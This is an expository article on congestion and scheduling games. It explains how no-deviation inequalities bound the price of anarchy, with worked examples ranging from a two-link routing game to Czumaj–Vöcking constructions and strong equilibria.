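# How no-deviation inequalities bound the cost of Nash equilibria in congestion games

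## Congestion games, Nash equilibrium and the price of anarchy

A congestion game models players who share resources such as roads, network links or servers, where the cost of using a resource depends on how many players use it. Each player chooses resources to minimize its own cost, given what the others do. The players are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them can lower its own cost by changing its choice alone. An equilibrium can cost the group more than an outcome that a central planner would impose. The price of anarchy measures this gap as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the best possible outcome.

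Computer scientists have proved sharp upper bounds on this ratio, and many of the proofs start from the fact that no player at an equilibrium can lower its cost by switching strategies alone. Each player's current cost is therefore at most what it would be after any such switch. A few well-chosen inequalities of this kind are often enough to compare the equilibrium with an optimal outcome, even when the two are very different.

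### Two drivers and two links

One game can have equilibria of different cost. Feige (2024) shows this in the lecture notes *Selfish Rounting and Price of Anarchy* with a network in which two drivers travel from the same start to the same destination, and each chooses one of two links. Link A is fast but narrow, and costs each driver x when x drivers use it. Link B is slow but wide, and costs each driver 2 however many use it.

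| Outcome | Cost to driver 1 | Cost to driver 2 | Total cost | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Driver 1 on A, driver 2 on B | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| Driver 1 on B, driver 2 on A | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Both on B | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |

When both drivers use A, each has a cost of 2, and a driver who moved to B would also have a cost of 2. This is an equilibrium because the definition requires only that neither driver can lower their own cost by moving. One driver on each link is also an equilibrium, since the driver on A would go from a cost of 1 to 2 by moving, and the driver on B would stay at 2. It is not an equilibrium for both drivers to use B, since either could lower their cost to 1 by moving to the empty link A.

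The optimal outcome has a total cost of 3 and the worst equilibrium has a total cost of 4, so the price of anarchy of this game is 4/3. The extra unit comes from the second driver to enter A, who incurs a cost of 2, the same as on B, but raises the first driver's cost from 1 to 2. The second driver considers only their own cost, so they ignore this increase. The best equilibrium is optimal. Feige therefore separates the price of anarchy from the price of stability, which divides the cost of the best equilibrium by the optimal cost and equals 1 here.

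The ratio depends on the tie between the two links. If B cost 1.9, a driver would leave the crowded link, and only the two optimal outcomes would remain as pure equilibria. If B cost 2.1, both drivers would strictly prefer A, and the ratio would be 4/3.1, or about 1.29. The loss is largest when the drivers are indifferent. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) measures how much players prefer their equilibrium choices to their choices at the optimum, and this measure is zero at the bad equilibrium of the two-link game.

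### The general definitions

A congestion game has a finite set $E$ of resources and $k$ players. Player $i$ has a set $S_i$ of available strategies, and each strategy is a subset of $E$. In a road network the resources are the road segments and a strategy is a route, that is, all the segments on one path from the player's origin to its destination. An outcome $s = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$ lists one strategy for each player. The load $x_e$ of a resource $e$ is the number of players whose strategies contain $e$. Every user of $e$ pays $c_e(x_e)$, and a player's cost is the sum over the resources it uses:

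$$C_i(s) = \sum_{e \in s_i} c_e(x_e).$$

*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) makes the usual assumption throughout that the cost functions are non-negative and never decrease as the load grows.

An outcome $s$ is a pure Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $s'_i$ in $S_i$,

$$C_i(s) \le C_i(s'_i, s_{-i}).$$

Here $s_{-i}$ denotes the strategies of all players other than $i$, which stay fixed. This is the no-deviation inequality. The left side is player $i$'s cost at the equilibrium, and the right side is its cost after switching to one particular alternative. For driver 1 at the bad equilibrium of the two-link game, with B as the alternative, the inequality is $2 \le 2$. A player has one such inequality for each route, and there can be enormously many routes, but the proofs usually need only one inequality per player.

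In a pure equilibrium, each player chooses a single strategy. In a mixed equilibrium, each player draws its strategy at random, independently of the others, and no player can lower its expected cost by changing its own probabilities. Suppose that in the two-link game driver 1 stays on A and driver 2 takes A with probability $q$. Driver 2's cost is 2 on either link. Driver 1's expected cost is $1 + q$, which is at most the 2 it would incur on B. Every value of $q$ therefore gives an equilibrium, with expected total cost $3 + q$, and the equilibrium is pure when $q$ is 0 or 1.

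To speak of the "cost" of an outcome one has to choose a social cost. The most common choice is the total cost, the sum of all the players' costs. There are two ways to compute it:

$$C(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} C_i(s) = \sum_{e \in E} x_e \, c_e(x_e).$$

The second form holds because each of the $x_e$ users of resource $e$ incurs a cost of $c_e(x_e)$. It gives $2 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 2 = 4$ when both drivers use A, and $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 3$ when one driver uses each link. This form is useful for comparing two outcomes resource by resource, without following individual players.

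In scheduling, the usual measure is the makespan, which is the largest load on any machine. The players are jobs, each job picks a machine, and a machine's load is the total size of its jobs divided by its speed. Whether an equilibrium is inefficient can depend on the measure. In the two-link game, the worst-off driver has a cost of 2 in all four outcomes, so the equilibrium that wastes a quarter of the total cost is optimal if only the worst-off driver's cost counts.

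An optimum, written $s^*$, is an outcome that minimises the chosen social cost, whether or not it is an equilibrium. The price of anarchy of a game is the social cost of its worst equilibrium divided by that of an optimum. For a class of games, it is the largest such ratio over the class, as *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) also defines it. More exactly, it is the supremum, since there may be no single worst game. One example therefore proves only a lower bound. Any class containing the two-link game, for instance, has a price of anarchy of at least 4/3. An upper bound must hold for every equilibrium of every game in the class.

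Because the price of anarchy is a ratio, it can change even when the players' incentives do not. Suppose we subtract 0.9 from the cost of both links, so that A costs $x - 0.9$ and B costs 1.1. Each driver uses exactly one link and saves 0.9 whichever it chooses, so the equilibria are unchanged. But the total cost of the worst equilibrium falls from 4 to 2.2 and the optimal total from 3 to 1.2, so the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.83. The standard bounds for affine cost functions, which have the form $ax + b$, require $a$ and $b$ to be non-negative. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that without this requirement the price of anarchy is unbounded, even in games with two players, two strategies each and at most four resources, and even when all costs stay positive at every load that can occur.

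### Why a pure equilibrium exists

Many games have no pure equilibrium at all; rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case. Congestion games in which every player adds the same amount to the load, called unweighted, always have one. The result is due to Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*. The proof assigns a number, now called the potential, to each outcome:

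$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{e \in E} \sum_{j=1}^{x_e} c_e(j).$$

For each resource, the potential adds up the costs its users would incur if they arrived one at a time and each bore the cost at the moment of arrival. When one player switches strategies, each resource it leaves loses its last term, $c_e(x_e)$, which was the player's cost there, and each resource it joins gains a term, $c_e(x_e + 1)$, which is the player's new cost there. The potential therefore changes by exactly the change in that player's cost. Since there are finitely many outcomes, some outcome minimizes the potential. No player can lower its cost by switching from that outcome, so it is a pure Nash equilibrium.

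Roughgarden (2007) points out in *Routing Games* that this argument needs no assumption about the cost functions, which may even decrease with load. The argument also shows that players who keep making improving moves, one at a time, eventually reach an equilibrium.

A congestion game may have no pure Nash equilibrium if players carry different amounts of traffic. Roughgarden gives a network with four paths and two players, one carrying one unit of traffic and the other two, in which no pair of choices is stable. When the larger player is on the second path, the smaller does best on the fourth. The larger then prefers the third path, the smaller moves to the first, and the larger returns to the second. Some of the costs in this network are quadratic. If all the costs are affine, a variant of the potential argument shows that a pure equilibrium exists for weighted players too.

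The potential is close in form to the total cost, so an outcome that minimises the potential should come near to minimising the total cost. As Roughgarden explains, this reasoning covers only the equilibrium with the smallest potential, and a game may have others. Take two resources $a$ and $b$, each costing $x$ per user at load $x$. Player 1 can use $a$ with no surcharge or $b$ with a surcharge of 0.5, and player 2 can use $b$ with no surcharge or $a$ with the same surcharge. If both avoid the surcharge, each has a cost of 1. If both incur it, each has a cost of 1.5, but a player who switched alone would have to share a resource and would have a cost of 2, so this outcome is also a strict equilibrium. Its potential is 3, against 2 for the first outcome, and any path of single moves between them has to pass through a potential of 3.5. A bound on the price of anarchy has to cover this second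 equilibrium as well, and the smallest potential gives no information about it.

### Where the ratio came from

Economists had long known that equilibria can be wasteful. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed measuring the waste by the worst equilibrium. They had the Internet in mind, where users act for themselves and no authority directs the traffic. Earlier studies had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which suits a designer who can nudge players towards a good outcome. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination at all. They drew a parallel with two established subjects in computer science, online algorithms, which are studied for the loss due to lack of information, and approximation algorithms, which are studied for the loss due to lack of computing power.

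Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou modelled parallel links from one origin to one destination. Each player sends a given amount of traffic over one link, and the player's cost is the total traffic on that link. Players may randomise, and the social cost is the expected value of the largest load. Suppose two players with one unit of traffic each choose between two identical links by tossing a fair coin. Each player's expected cost is 3/2 on either link, the player's own unit plus half of the other's, so neither gains by changing. They choose the same link half of the time, so the expected largest load is also 3/2. The optimum puts one player on each link and has a largest load of 1. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links the ratio of the social cost at equilibrium to the optimum never exceeds 3/2, for any number of players and any amounts of traffic. For more links,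 they left a gap between their lower and upper bounds. Czumaj and Vöcking (2002) closed it in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*.

The 1999 paper used the name "coordination ratio", but the abstract of the journal version, *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009), uses "price of anarchy".

### Bounding an equilibrium that nobody has found

In a game with two drivers, one can list all four outcomes and read off the ratio. A network of realistic size has too many outcomes to list, and finding even one equilibrium can be too hard. Rosenthal's argument guarantees that improving moves eventually end, but *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) recalls that this can take exponentially long. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding a pure equilibrium is complete for PLS, a class of problems that ask for a local optimum. It is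 therefore as hard as any problem in that class, and no efficient method is known that solves them all. Finding an equilibrium remains hard when players can randomise. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, show that finding a mixed equilibrium of a network congestion game is complete for a related class, CLS, even when every cost is proportional to the load. They regard this as strong evidence that the problem is intractable.

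A bound on equilibrium cost must hold for every equilibrium, because a game may have several and theory gives no way to predict which one the players will reach. We must also prove it without an explicit description of any equilibrium. The no-deviation inequalities suit this task because they hold at every equilibrium by definition, and we can choose which alternative strategy to put on the right-hand side.

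In the two-link game, each driver can always take link B at a cost of 2, so at any equilibrium each driver's cost is at most 2 and the total is at most 4. The optimum costs 3, so the ratio is at most 4/3. This argument doesn't require finding the equilibria. It also works for 1,000 drivers if B costs 1,000. Each driver's cost at equilibrium is then at most 1,000, and the total is at most 1,000,000. The optimum puts 500 drivers on each link and costs 750,000, so the bound is again 4/3.

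This is easy for link B because its cost does not depend on how many drivers use it. The cost of most resources does depend on the number of users, so the right-hand side of the inequality contains a term that depends on the other players' unknown equilibrium choices. The main step in the proofs is to bound this term using only the costs of the equilibrium and the optimum.

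## Bounding the makespan on parallel machines

In a scheduling game with $n$ jobs and $m$ machines, let $w_i$ be the size of job $i$, $s_j$ the speed of machine $j$, and $\ell_j$ its load, the total job size divided by the speed. Each job's cost is the load of its machine, so it depends on every job there, including those that arrived later. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou considered this realistic when a machine breaks its jobs into packets and processes them in rotation, so that they all finish at about the same time. The social cost is the makespan.

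Suppose job $i$ is on machine $j$ at a pure equilibrium. A move to machine $r$ would add $w_i/s_r$ to the load there, so the no-deviation inequality is

$$\ell_j \le \ell_r + \frac{w_i}{s_r}.$$

The makespan is the maximum of the jobs' costs, not their sum, so the proofs apply the no-deviation inequality to a few chosen jobs and machines instead of adding it up over all jobs. They then compare the result with OPT, the optimal makespan, using two facts. No job is larger than OPT times the highest speed, because an optimal schedule runs every job on some machine. The total size of the jobs is at most OPT times the total speed, because the same schedule finishes all of them by time OPT.

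Some equilibrium always has the optimal makespan, so the price of stability is 1 and only the suboptimal equilibria need a bound. When a job moves to lower its cost, the new load of the machine it joins is smaller than the old load of the machine it left, so the move cannot raise the makespan. Gairing, Lücking and colleagues (2005), in *Structure and complexity of extreme Nash equilibria*, use this to show that jobs can start from an optimal schedule, make improving moves until none remains, and reach an equilibrium that is still optimal.

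### Identical machines

Let all speeds be 1, and let $L$ be the makespan of some pure equilibrium. Take a machine with load $L$. If it holds a single job, that job has size $L$, and the optimum has to run it too, so the equilibrium is optimal. Otherwise the machine holds at least two jobs, and the smallest of them has some size $w \le L/2$. This job would not lower its cost by moving to another machine $r$, so $L \le \ell_r + w$, and

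$$\ell_r \ge L - w \ge \frac{L}{2}.$$

Every other machine is at least half as full as the fullest one. The loads therefore add up to at least $L + (m-1)L/2 = (m+1)L/2$. The optimum cannot be smaller than the average load, which is at least $(m+1)L/(2m)$. Dividing gives

$$\frac{L}{\text{OPT}} \le \frac{2m}{m+1} = 2 - \frac{2}{m+1}.$$

The bound is 4/3 for two machines, 3/2 for three and about 1.82 for ten, and it stays below 2 for any number.

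This proof uses only one job's no-deviation inequalities, so it works for any schedule in which no job on the fullest machine can gain by moving, even if jobs on other machines could. Scheduling researchers call such schedules jump optimal. According to Gairing and colleagues, Finn and Horowitz proved the bound for these schedules in 1979, twenty years before anyone defined the price of anarchy. Schuurman and Vredeveld later showed that the bound is tight.

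A family of games reaches the bound exactly. The first machine has two jobs of size 1, and each of the others has $m$ jobs of size $1/m$, so the first machine has load 2 and the others have load 1. A unit job would still have a cost of 2 after a move, and a small job's cost would rise from 1 to at least $1 + 1/m$, so this is an equilibrium with makespan 2. The total size is $m+1$, so the optimum is at least $1 + 1/m$. An assignment reaches that value if it puts the unit jobs on separate machines with one small job each, and $m+1$ small jobs on each of the remaining $m-2$ machines. With three machines, the equilibrium has loads of 2, 1 and 1, and the optimum has a load of 4/3 on every machine. As in the two-link game, the players who cause the loss are indifferent between staying and leaving.

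Gairing and colleagues use a variant of this game to show that the worst equilibrium of a given game is hard to compute. They keep the two unit jobs but let the small jobs have arbitrary small sizes that add up to $m-1$. If the unit jobs share a machine at an equilibrium, every other machine must have a load of at least 1, so the small jobs must split into $m-1$ groups that each add up to exactly 1. Deciding whether such a split exists is a bin-packing problem, which is NP-complete. If there is no such split, every equilibrium separates the unit jobs and has a makespan only slightly above $1 + 1/m$. So no efficient algorithm can approximate the makespan of the worst equilibrium within a factor smaller than $2 - 2/(m+1)$, unless P = NP. An algorithm that returns any equilibrium achieves this factor, because every equilibrium has a makespan between OPT and $2 - 2/(m+1)$ times OPT.

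### Jobs that choose once, in order of arrival

A slightly larger number, $2 - 1/m$, also appears in the literature on identical machines. It belongs to list scheduling, which Graham analysed in 1966. Jobs arrive one at a time, and each goes to the machine with the smallest load at that moment and stays there. Let $w$ be the size of the last job to join the machine that ends up fullest, with load $L$. When this job arrived, its machine had load $L - w$ and every other machine had at least as much. The total size is therefore at least $m(L-w) + w$, which gives

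$$\text{OPT} \ge L - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) w.$$

OPT is also at least $w$, so $L \le (2 - 1/m)\,\text{OPT}$. The equilibrium proof gives a smaller bound because it can use the smallest job on the machine, which makes up at most half of the load, while the last job to arrive may make up much more.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games*, give an instance that reaches $2 - 1/m$. First $m(m-1)$ jobs of size 1 arrive and spread evenly, and then one job of size $m$ arrives. With three machines the final loads are 5, 2 and 2, while the optimum puts the large job on its own machine and has a makespan of 3. The schedule is an equilibrium in their model because each machine serves its jobs in order of arrival, so the unit jobs finish before the large one starts and gain nothing by moving. It would not be an equilibrium if each job's cost were the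 full load of its machine. Each of the two unit jobs beside the large one would then have a cost of 5 and could lower it to 3 by moving, and once both had moved, the schedule would be optimal.

Chen and Huang's main result concerns production lines, in which every job passes through the same sequence of stages. Each stage has its own set of identical machines, and an arriving job joins the least-loaded one. If $m$ is the largest number of machines in any stage, the worst ratio of the resulting makespan to the optimal makespan, OPT, lies between $2 - 1/m$ and $3 - 1/m$. The lower bound comes from the single-stage instance, with all other stages made infinitely fast. For the upper bound, Chen and Huang show that the makespan is at most $2 - 1/m$ times the time the largest job needs to run through all the stages without waiting, plus the total size of the jobs divided by the capacity of the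 slowest stage. The largest job's running time and the second term are each at most OPT, which gives $3 - 1/m$.

Both numbers measure greedy behaviour, which may not be an equilibrium when there are several stages. In Chen and Huang's example, a job of size 10 and a job of size 1 pass through three stages. If the large job goes first at the first stage, the small one overtakes it at the second and blocks it at the third, and the large job finishes at time 121.2. If the large job instead waits for the small one at the first stage, it finishes at time 113. Chen and Huang therefore suggest the name "price of greediness" for their ratio.

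### Machines with different speeds

Equilibria can be worse when the machines differ in speed. Suppose there are two machines with speeds 1 and $\varphi = (1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$, and two jobs with sizes 1 and $\varphi$. The optimum puts each job on the machine whose speed equals its size, so both loads are 1. If the jobs are swapped, the large job has a cost of $\varphi$ on the slow machine. Its cost after joining the small job on the fast machine would be $(1+\varphi)/\varphi = \varphi$, so it gains nothing by moving. The small job has a cost of about 0.62, which would rise if it moved. The swapped schedule is therefore an equilibrium, and its makespan is about 1.618 times the optimum, compared with at most 4/3 times for two machines of equal speed. According to *The price of anarchy on uniformly related machines revisited* (Epstein and van Stee, 2009), this is the worst ratio for a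 pure equilibrium on two machines, and the worst ratio for three machines is exactly 2.

The argument for identical machines fails here because a slow machine can be almost empty and still be a poor choice for a large job. Czumaj and Vöcking instead track how quickly the loads can fall from the fastest machine to the slowest. Milosavljevic (2004) gives a readable account of their proof in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy in the KP Model*. Number the machines so that $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge s_m$, and let $c$ be the largest load at the equilibrium. For each whole number $k \ge 1$, let $J_k$ be the largest number such that machines $1, \dots, J_k$ all have a load of at least $k \cdot \text{OPT}$, or 0 if machine 1 has a smaller load.

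The load on the fastest machine, machine 1, is within OPT of the maximum load $c$. Any job on the fullest machine has size at most $s_1 \cdot \text{OPT}$, because the optimal schedule runs it on some machine in time at most OPT and no machine is faster than machine 1. Moving the job to machine 1 would therefore add at most OPT to that machine's load. The no-deviation inequality then gives $c \le \ell_1 + \text{OPT}$, so $\ell_1 \ge c - \text{OPT}$. If $K = \lfloor c/\text{OPT} \rfloor - 1$, then machine 1 has a load of at least $K \cdot \text{OPT}$, and $J_K \ge 1$.

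The main step is to show that

$$J_k \ge (k+1)\, J_{k+1}.$$

Consider the jobs on machines $1, \dots, J_{k+1}$, each of which has a cost of at least $(k+1)\,\text{OPT}$. Suppose first that $J_k < m$, and let $q = J_k + 1$. This is the first machine with a load below $k \cdot \text{OPT}$. None of these jobs would gain by moving to $q$, so for a job of size $w$ we have

$$(k+1)\,\text{OPT} \le \ell_q + \frac{w}{s_q} < k\,\text{OPT} + \frac{w}{s_q}.$$

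Hence $w > s_q \cdot \text{OPT}$. An optimal schedule cannot run such a job on machine $q$ or any later one, because the job alone would push the load there above OPT. All these jobs must therefore run on machines $1, \dots, J_k$, which is automatic if $J_k = m$. Their total size is at least $(k+1)\,\text{OPT}\,(s_1 + \dots + s_{J_{k+1}})$, and the first $J_k$ machines can process at most $\text{OPT}\,(s_1 + \dots + s_{J_k})$ within the optimal makespan. So the first $J_k$ machines have at least $k+1$ times the combined speed of the first $J_{k+1}$. Since the additional machines are no faster than those before them, $J_k \ge (k+1)J_{k+1}$.

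If we chain these inequalities together, we get

$$m \ge J_1 \ge 2J_2 \ge 2 \cdot 3\, J_3 \ge \dots \ge K!\, J_K \ge K!.$$

The number of machines needed for an equilibrium therefore grows factorially with its ratio. With 100 machines, $K$ is at most 4, because $5! = 120$ exceeds 100, and the ratio is below 6. With a million machines, $K$ is at most 9 and the ratio is below 11. Because the logarithm of $K!$ grows like $K \log K$, the ratio is $O(\log m/\log\log m)$.

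A similar argument bounds the ratio by the spread of the speeds. The jobs on the first $J_{k+2}$ machines do not all fit there in the optimum, so at least one of them runs on a later machine. Its size is at most OPT times the speed of machine $J_{k+2}+1$. At the equilibrium, this job would not gain by moving to machine $J_k+1$, although the load there is lower by more than $2\,\text{OPT}$, so its size is more than $2\,\text{OPT}$ times the speed of machine $J_k+1$. Machine $J_{k+2}+1$ is therefore more than twice as fast as machine $J_k+1$, and the ratio is $O(\log(s_1/s_m))$, no matter how many machines there are.

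Epstein and van Stee found that the number of different speeds matters most. If the machines have at most $p$ speeds, the worst ratio over all such games is exactly $p+1$, so it does not keep growing as we add machines of the same speeds. In their proof, each time the load falls by another OPT along the ordered list of machines, the speed must also fall. With two speeds the worst ratio is 3, and a game with one fast machine and many identical slow ones can approach it.

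### A family of games with the same growth

Czumaj and Vöcking also found equilibria whose ratio grows as fast as the upper bound allows. For a given number $K$, their construction has one group of machines for each $k$ from 0 to $K$. Group $k$ has $K!/k!$ machines of speed $2^k$, each holding $k$ jobs of size $2^k$. Each job adds 1 to the load of its machine, so every machine in group $k$ has load $k$.

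To check that this is an equilibrium, take a job in group $k$. If it moved to another machine in its own group or a faster one, it would join a load of at least $k$ and increase it. If it moved to a machine in a slower group $j$, the load there would become $j + 2^{k-j}$, which is at least $k+1$ because $2^d \ge d+1$ for every whole number $d \ge 0$. Every move therefore makes the job strictly worse off.

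Moving each job of group $k$ to its own machine in group $k-1$ gives a better schedule. Group $k$ has $k \cdot K!/k! = K!/(k-1)!$ jobs, which is the number of machines in group $k-1$. Each job now runs at half its previous speed, so its machine has load $2^k/2^{k-1} = 2$. The optimum is therefore at most 2, and the ratio is at least $K/2$.

For $K = 3$ there are 16 machines and 15 jobs:

| Group | Machines | Speed | Jobs on each machine | Load at equilibrium | Lowest cost after a move |
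|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 of size 8 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 of size 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 of size 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 6 | 1 | none | 0 | – |

In the better schedule, the three jobs of size 8 go to the three machines of speed 4, the six jobs of size 4 go to the machines of speed 2, and the six jobs of size 2 go to the machines of speed 1. The fastest machine is idle. No schedule has a makespan below 2, because that would require all three jobs of size 8 to share the machine of speed 8, giving it a load of 3. So the ratio is exactly 3/2.

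That is less than the ratio of 2 that three machines can reach. The construction first exceeds 2 at $K = 5$, with 326 machines and a ratio of 2.5. It is useful because of how fast its ratio grows. The number of machines $m$ is at most $e \cdot K!$, so $K$ grows in proportion to $\log m/\log\log m$, and the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor.

### Jobs that choose at random

When jobs randomise, the social cost is the expected value of the largest load. The no-deviation inequalities now compare expected costs, and they bound a different quantity, the largest expected load of any one machine. For identical machines this takes one line. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that job $i$ chooses machine $j$, and let $\bar\ell_j$ be the expected load of machine $j$. If job $i$ chose machine $j$ for certain, its expected cost would be $\bar\ell_j + (1 - p_{ij})w_i$. At equilibrium, job $i$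 only uses machines where this value is smallest, and the smallest value is at most the average over all $m$ machines:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r} w_r + \frac{m-1}{m}\, w_i \le \left(2 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\text{OPT}.$$

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou concluded that no machine has an expected load above $(2 - 1/m)\,\text{OPT}$.

The expected largest load can be higher than that. In the earlier example of two unit jobs that toss coins, both expected loads are 1, the same as the optimum, but the expected largest load is 3/2. The worst pure equilibrium on two identical machines has a ratio of only 4/3. (A table in Chen and Huang gives 3/2 as the value for pure equilibria, but it is the mixed one.)

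To prove that 3/2 is the maximum for two machines, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had to take account of collisions. Let $q_i$ be the probability that job $i$ ends up on the fullest machine, with a fixed rule for ties. The social cost is then $\sum_i q_i w_i$. Two jobs $i$ and $k$ can both be on the fullest machine only if they are on the same machine, which happens with some probability $t_{ik}$, so $q_i + q_k \le 1 + t_{ik}$. The equilibrium condition limits the collisions. Job $i$'s expected cost is its own size plus $\sum_{k \ne i} t_{ik} w_k$, and by the averaging bound above with $m = 2$, this sum is at most half the total size of the other jobs. If we multiply $q_i + q_k \le 1 + t_{ik}$ by $w_k$ and add over all $k \ne i$, we get

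$$\sum_{k \neq i} (q_i + q_k)\, w_k \le \frac{3}{2} \sum_{k \neq i} w_k.$$

With $W$ for the total size of all jobs, this rearranges to

$$\sum_k q_k w_k \le \left(\tfrac32 - q_i\right) W + \left(2q_i - \tfrac32\right) w_i.$$

If some job has $3/4 \le q_i \le 1$, both coefficients on the right are non-negative, so substituting $W \le 2\,\text{OPT}$ and $w_i \le \text{OPT}$ gives a bound of $\tfrac32\,\text{OPT}$. If every job has $q_i < 3/4$, the social cost is at most $\tfrac34 W$, which is also at most $\tfrac32\,\text{OPT}$.

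The gap between pure and mixed equilibria widens with more machines. Suppose $m$ unit jobs each choose uniformly among $m$ identical machines. Each job faces the same expected load on every machine, so this is an equilibrium, and the optimal makespan is 1. For three machines there are 27 equally likely outcomes. The largest load is 1 in six of them, 2 in eighteen and 3 in three, so the expected makespan is 17/9, or about 1.89. A pure equilibrium on three identical machines has a ratio of at most 3/2. For general $m$, the expected makespan equals the expected number of balls in the fullest bin when $m$ balls are thrown at random into $m$ bins, which grows like $\log m/\log\log m$. The ratio for mixed equilibria is therefore unbounded, even on identical machines, where the ratio for pure equilibria stays below 2.

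An upper bound for mixed equilibria also requires showing that the actual loads rarely rise far above their expected values. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou showed this using little about the equilibrium beyond the bound on expected loads, and their bound for $m$ identical machines grew like $\sqrt{m \log m}$. Czumaj and Vöcking obtained a much smaller bound by using the no-deviation inequalities a second time.

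Milosavljevic presents their argument as follows. The largest expected load, $\bar c$, is $O(\log m/\log\log m)$ times OPT, because the factorial argument for different speeds also works for expected loads. The jobs that may land on a given machine fall into two kinds. A job that chooses the machine with probability above 1/4 contributes at most four times its expected contribution, so together these jobs add at most $4\bar c$. For a job with probability at most 1/4, the no-deviation inequality limits the load it can add. Unless the machine is among the most heavily loaded, another machine is at least twice as fast and has an expected load at most $3\,\text{OPT}$ higher. If the job would add $x$ to the load of the current machine, it would add at most $x/2$ to the faster one. Switching would not lower the job's expected cost, so $\tfrac34 x \le 3\,\text{OPT} + \tfrac12 x$, which gives $x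 \le 12\,\text{OPT}$. For the most heavily loaded machines, a comparison with machine 1 gives a similar limit.

The remaining load is a sum of independent contributions, none of them large. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on such sums, shows that the probability of a large excess over the mean falls very quickly. Multiplying that probability by $m$ covers all the machines at once. The expected largest load is then at most a constant times

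$$\frac{\log m}{\log\left(\log m \cdot \text{OPT}/\bar c\right)} \cdot \text{OPT}.$$

On identical machines, $\bar c$ is below $2\,\text{OPT}$, and the bound is of order $\log m/\log\log m$, the same as for balls in bins. When machines have different speeds, $\bar c/\text{OPT}$ can be as large as $\log m/\log\log m$, which shrinks the expression inside the outer logarithm to about $\log\log m$. The bound then becomes $\log m/\log\log\log m$.

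This bound is also tight up to a constant. Czumaj and Vöcking start from their pure example, make about $\sqrt m$ copies of it, and let the jobs on the fastest machines choose at random among those machines. The expected loads stay the same, but by chance some fast machine receives many more jobs than average.

The fully mixed equilibrium, in which every job uses every machine with positive probability, is not always the worst equilibrium. Gairing and colleagues conjectured that it was, and proved that, where it exists, no pure equilibrium is worse. Fischer and Vöcking's *On the Structure and Complexity of Worst-Case Equilibria* gives a counterexample on identical machines and shows that the fully mixed equilibrium cannot be used to approximate the price of anarchy within a reasonable factor.

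### When machines suit some jobs and not others

So far a job has had one size, and a fast machine has been fast for all jobs. Machines are called unrelated if each job may have a different running time on each machine. Two jobs on two such machines are enough to make the ratio as large as we like, as in an example that Giessler, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential Solutions in Machine Scheduling Games*, present:

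| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on machine 1 | 1 | $\ell$ |
| Time on machine 2 | $\ell$ | 1 |

The optimum puts job 1 on machine 1 and job 2 on machine 2, and has a makespan of 1. If the jobs are swapped, each has a cost of $\ell$. A job that moved alone to its good machine would share it with the other job and have a cost of $\ell + 1$. The swapped schedule is therefore a strict equilibrium with a ratio of $\ell$. The no-deviation inequality for both jobs is $\ell \le \ell + 1$, which holds for every $\ell$ and gives no upper bound, because the cost of each job's deviation includes the time that the other job takes on the wrong machine.

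If jobs choose one after another and each foresees how the later ones will respond, the ratio becomes bounded for a fixed number of jobs. Hassin and Yovel conjectured that it is at most 3 on two unrelated machines. Giessler and colleagues refuted this with five-job instances whose ratio comes arbitrarily close to 4. They also showed that the worst ratio on two machines grows at least linearly with the number of jobs if ties can be broken arbitrarily.

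Restricted machines lie between these cases. Each job has a single size but may use only some of the machines. Gairing, Lücking and colleagues (2006) proved in *The Price of Anarchy for Restricted Parallel Links* that the worst ratio for pure equilibria on machines of equal speed is again of order $\log m/\log\log m$. Restrictions alone can thus raise the worst ratio to the same order as different speeds do when every job may use every machine. With both restrictions and different speeds, the worst ratio is at least $m-1$ and less than $m$.

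Their lower-bound example for four machines has speeds 6, 6, 3 and 1 and three jobs of sizes 6, 6 and 3. Job $i$ may use only machine $i$ or machine $i+1$. If each job takes the first of its two machines, all loads are at most 1. If each takes the second, the costs are 1, 2 and 3. If one job then moved back to its first machine, its cost would be $(6+3)/3 = 3$ for the third job, $(6+6)/6 = 2$ for the second and $6/6 = 1$ for the first. No job gains by moving alone, so the second assignment is a Nash equilibrium, and its makespan is 3 times the optimum.

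### Equilibria that no group can improve on

In the example with unrelated machines, both jobs would gain by swapping places. This cannot happen in a strong equilibrium, where no group of players can change strategies together and strictly lower every member's cost. Since a group may consist of one player, every strong equilibrium is also a pure Nash equilibrium, so the worst strong equilibrium is no worse than the worst Nash equilibrium.

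In *Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing*, Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues (2007) show that the Czumaj–Vöcking schedules fail this test when $K$ is above 8. When $K = 12$, for example, the fastest machine holds 12 jobs and has load 12. Suppose these jobs move one to each of 12 machines that are a quarter as fast, where the load is 10 and each newcomer adds 4, while three of the original jobs on each of those machines move to the fastest one. Each slower machine ends with a load of $10 + 4 - 3 = 11$, so the load for the newcomers falls from 12 to 11. The fastest machine ends with 36 jobs that each add 1/4, so the load for these jobs falls from 10 to 9.

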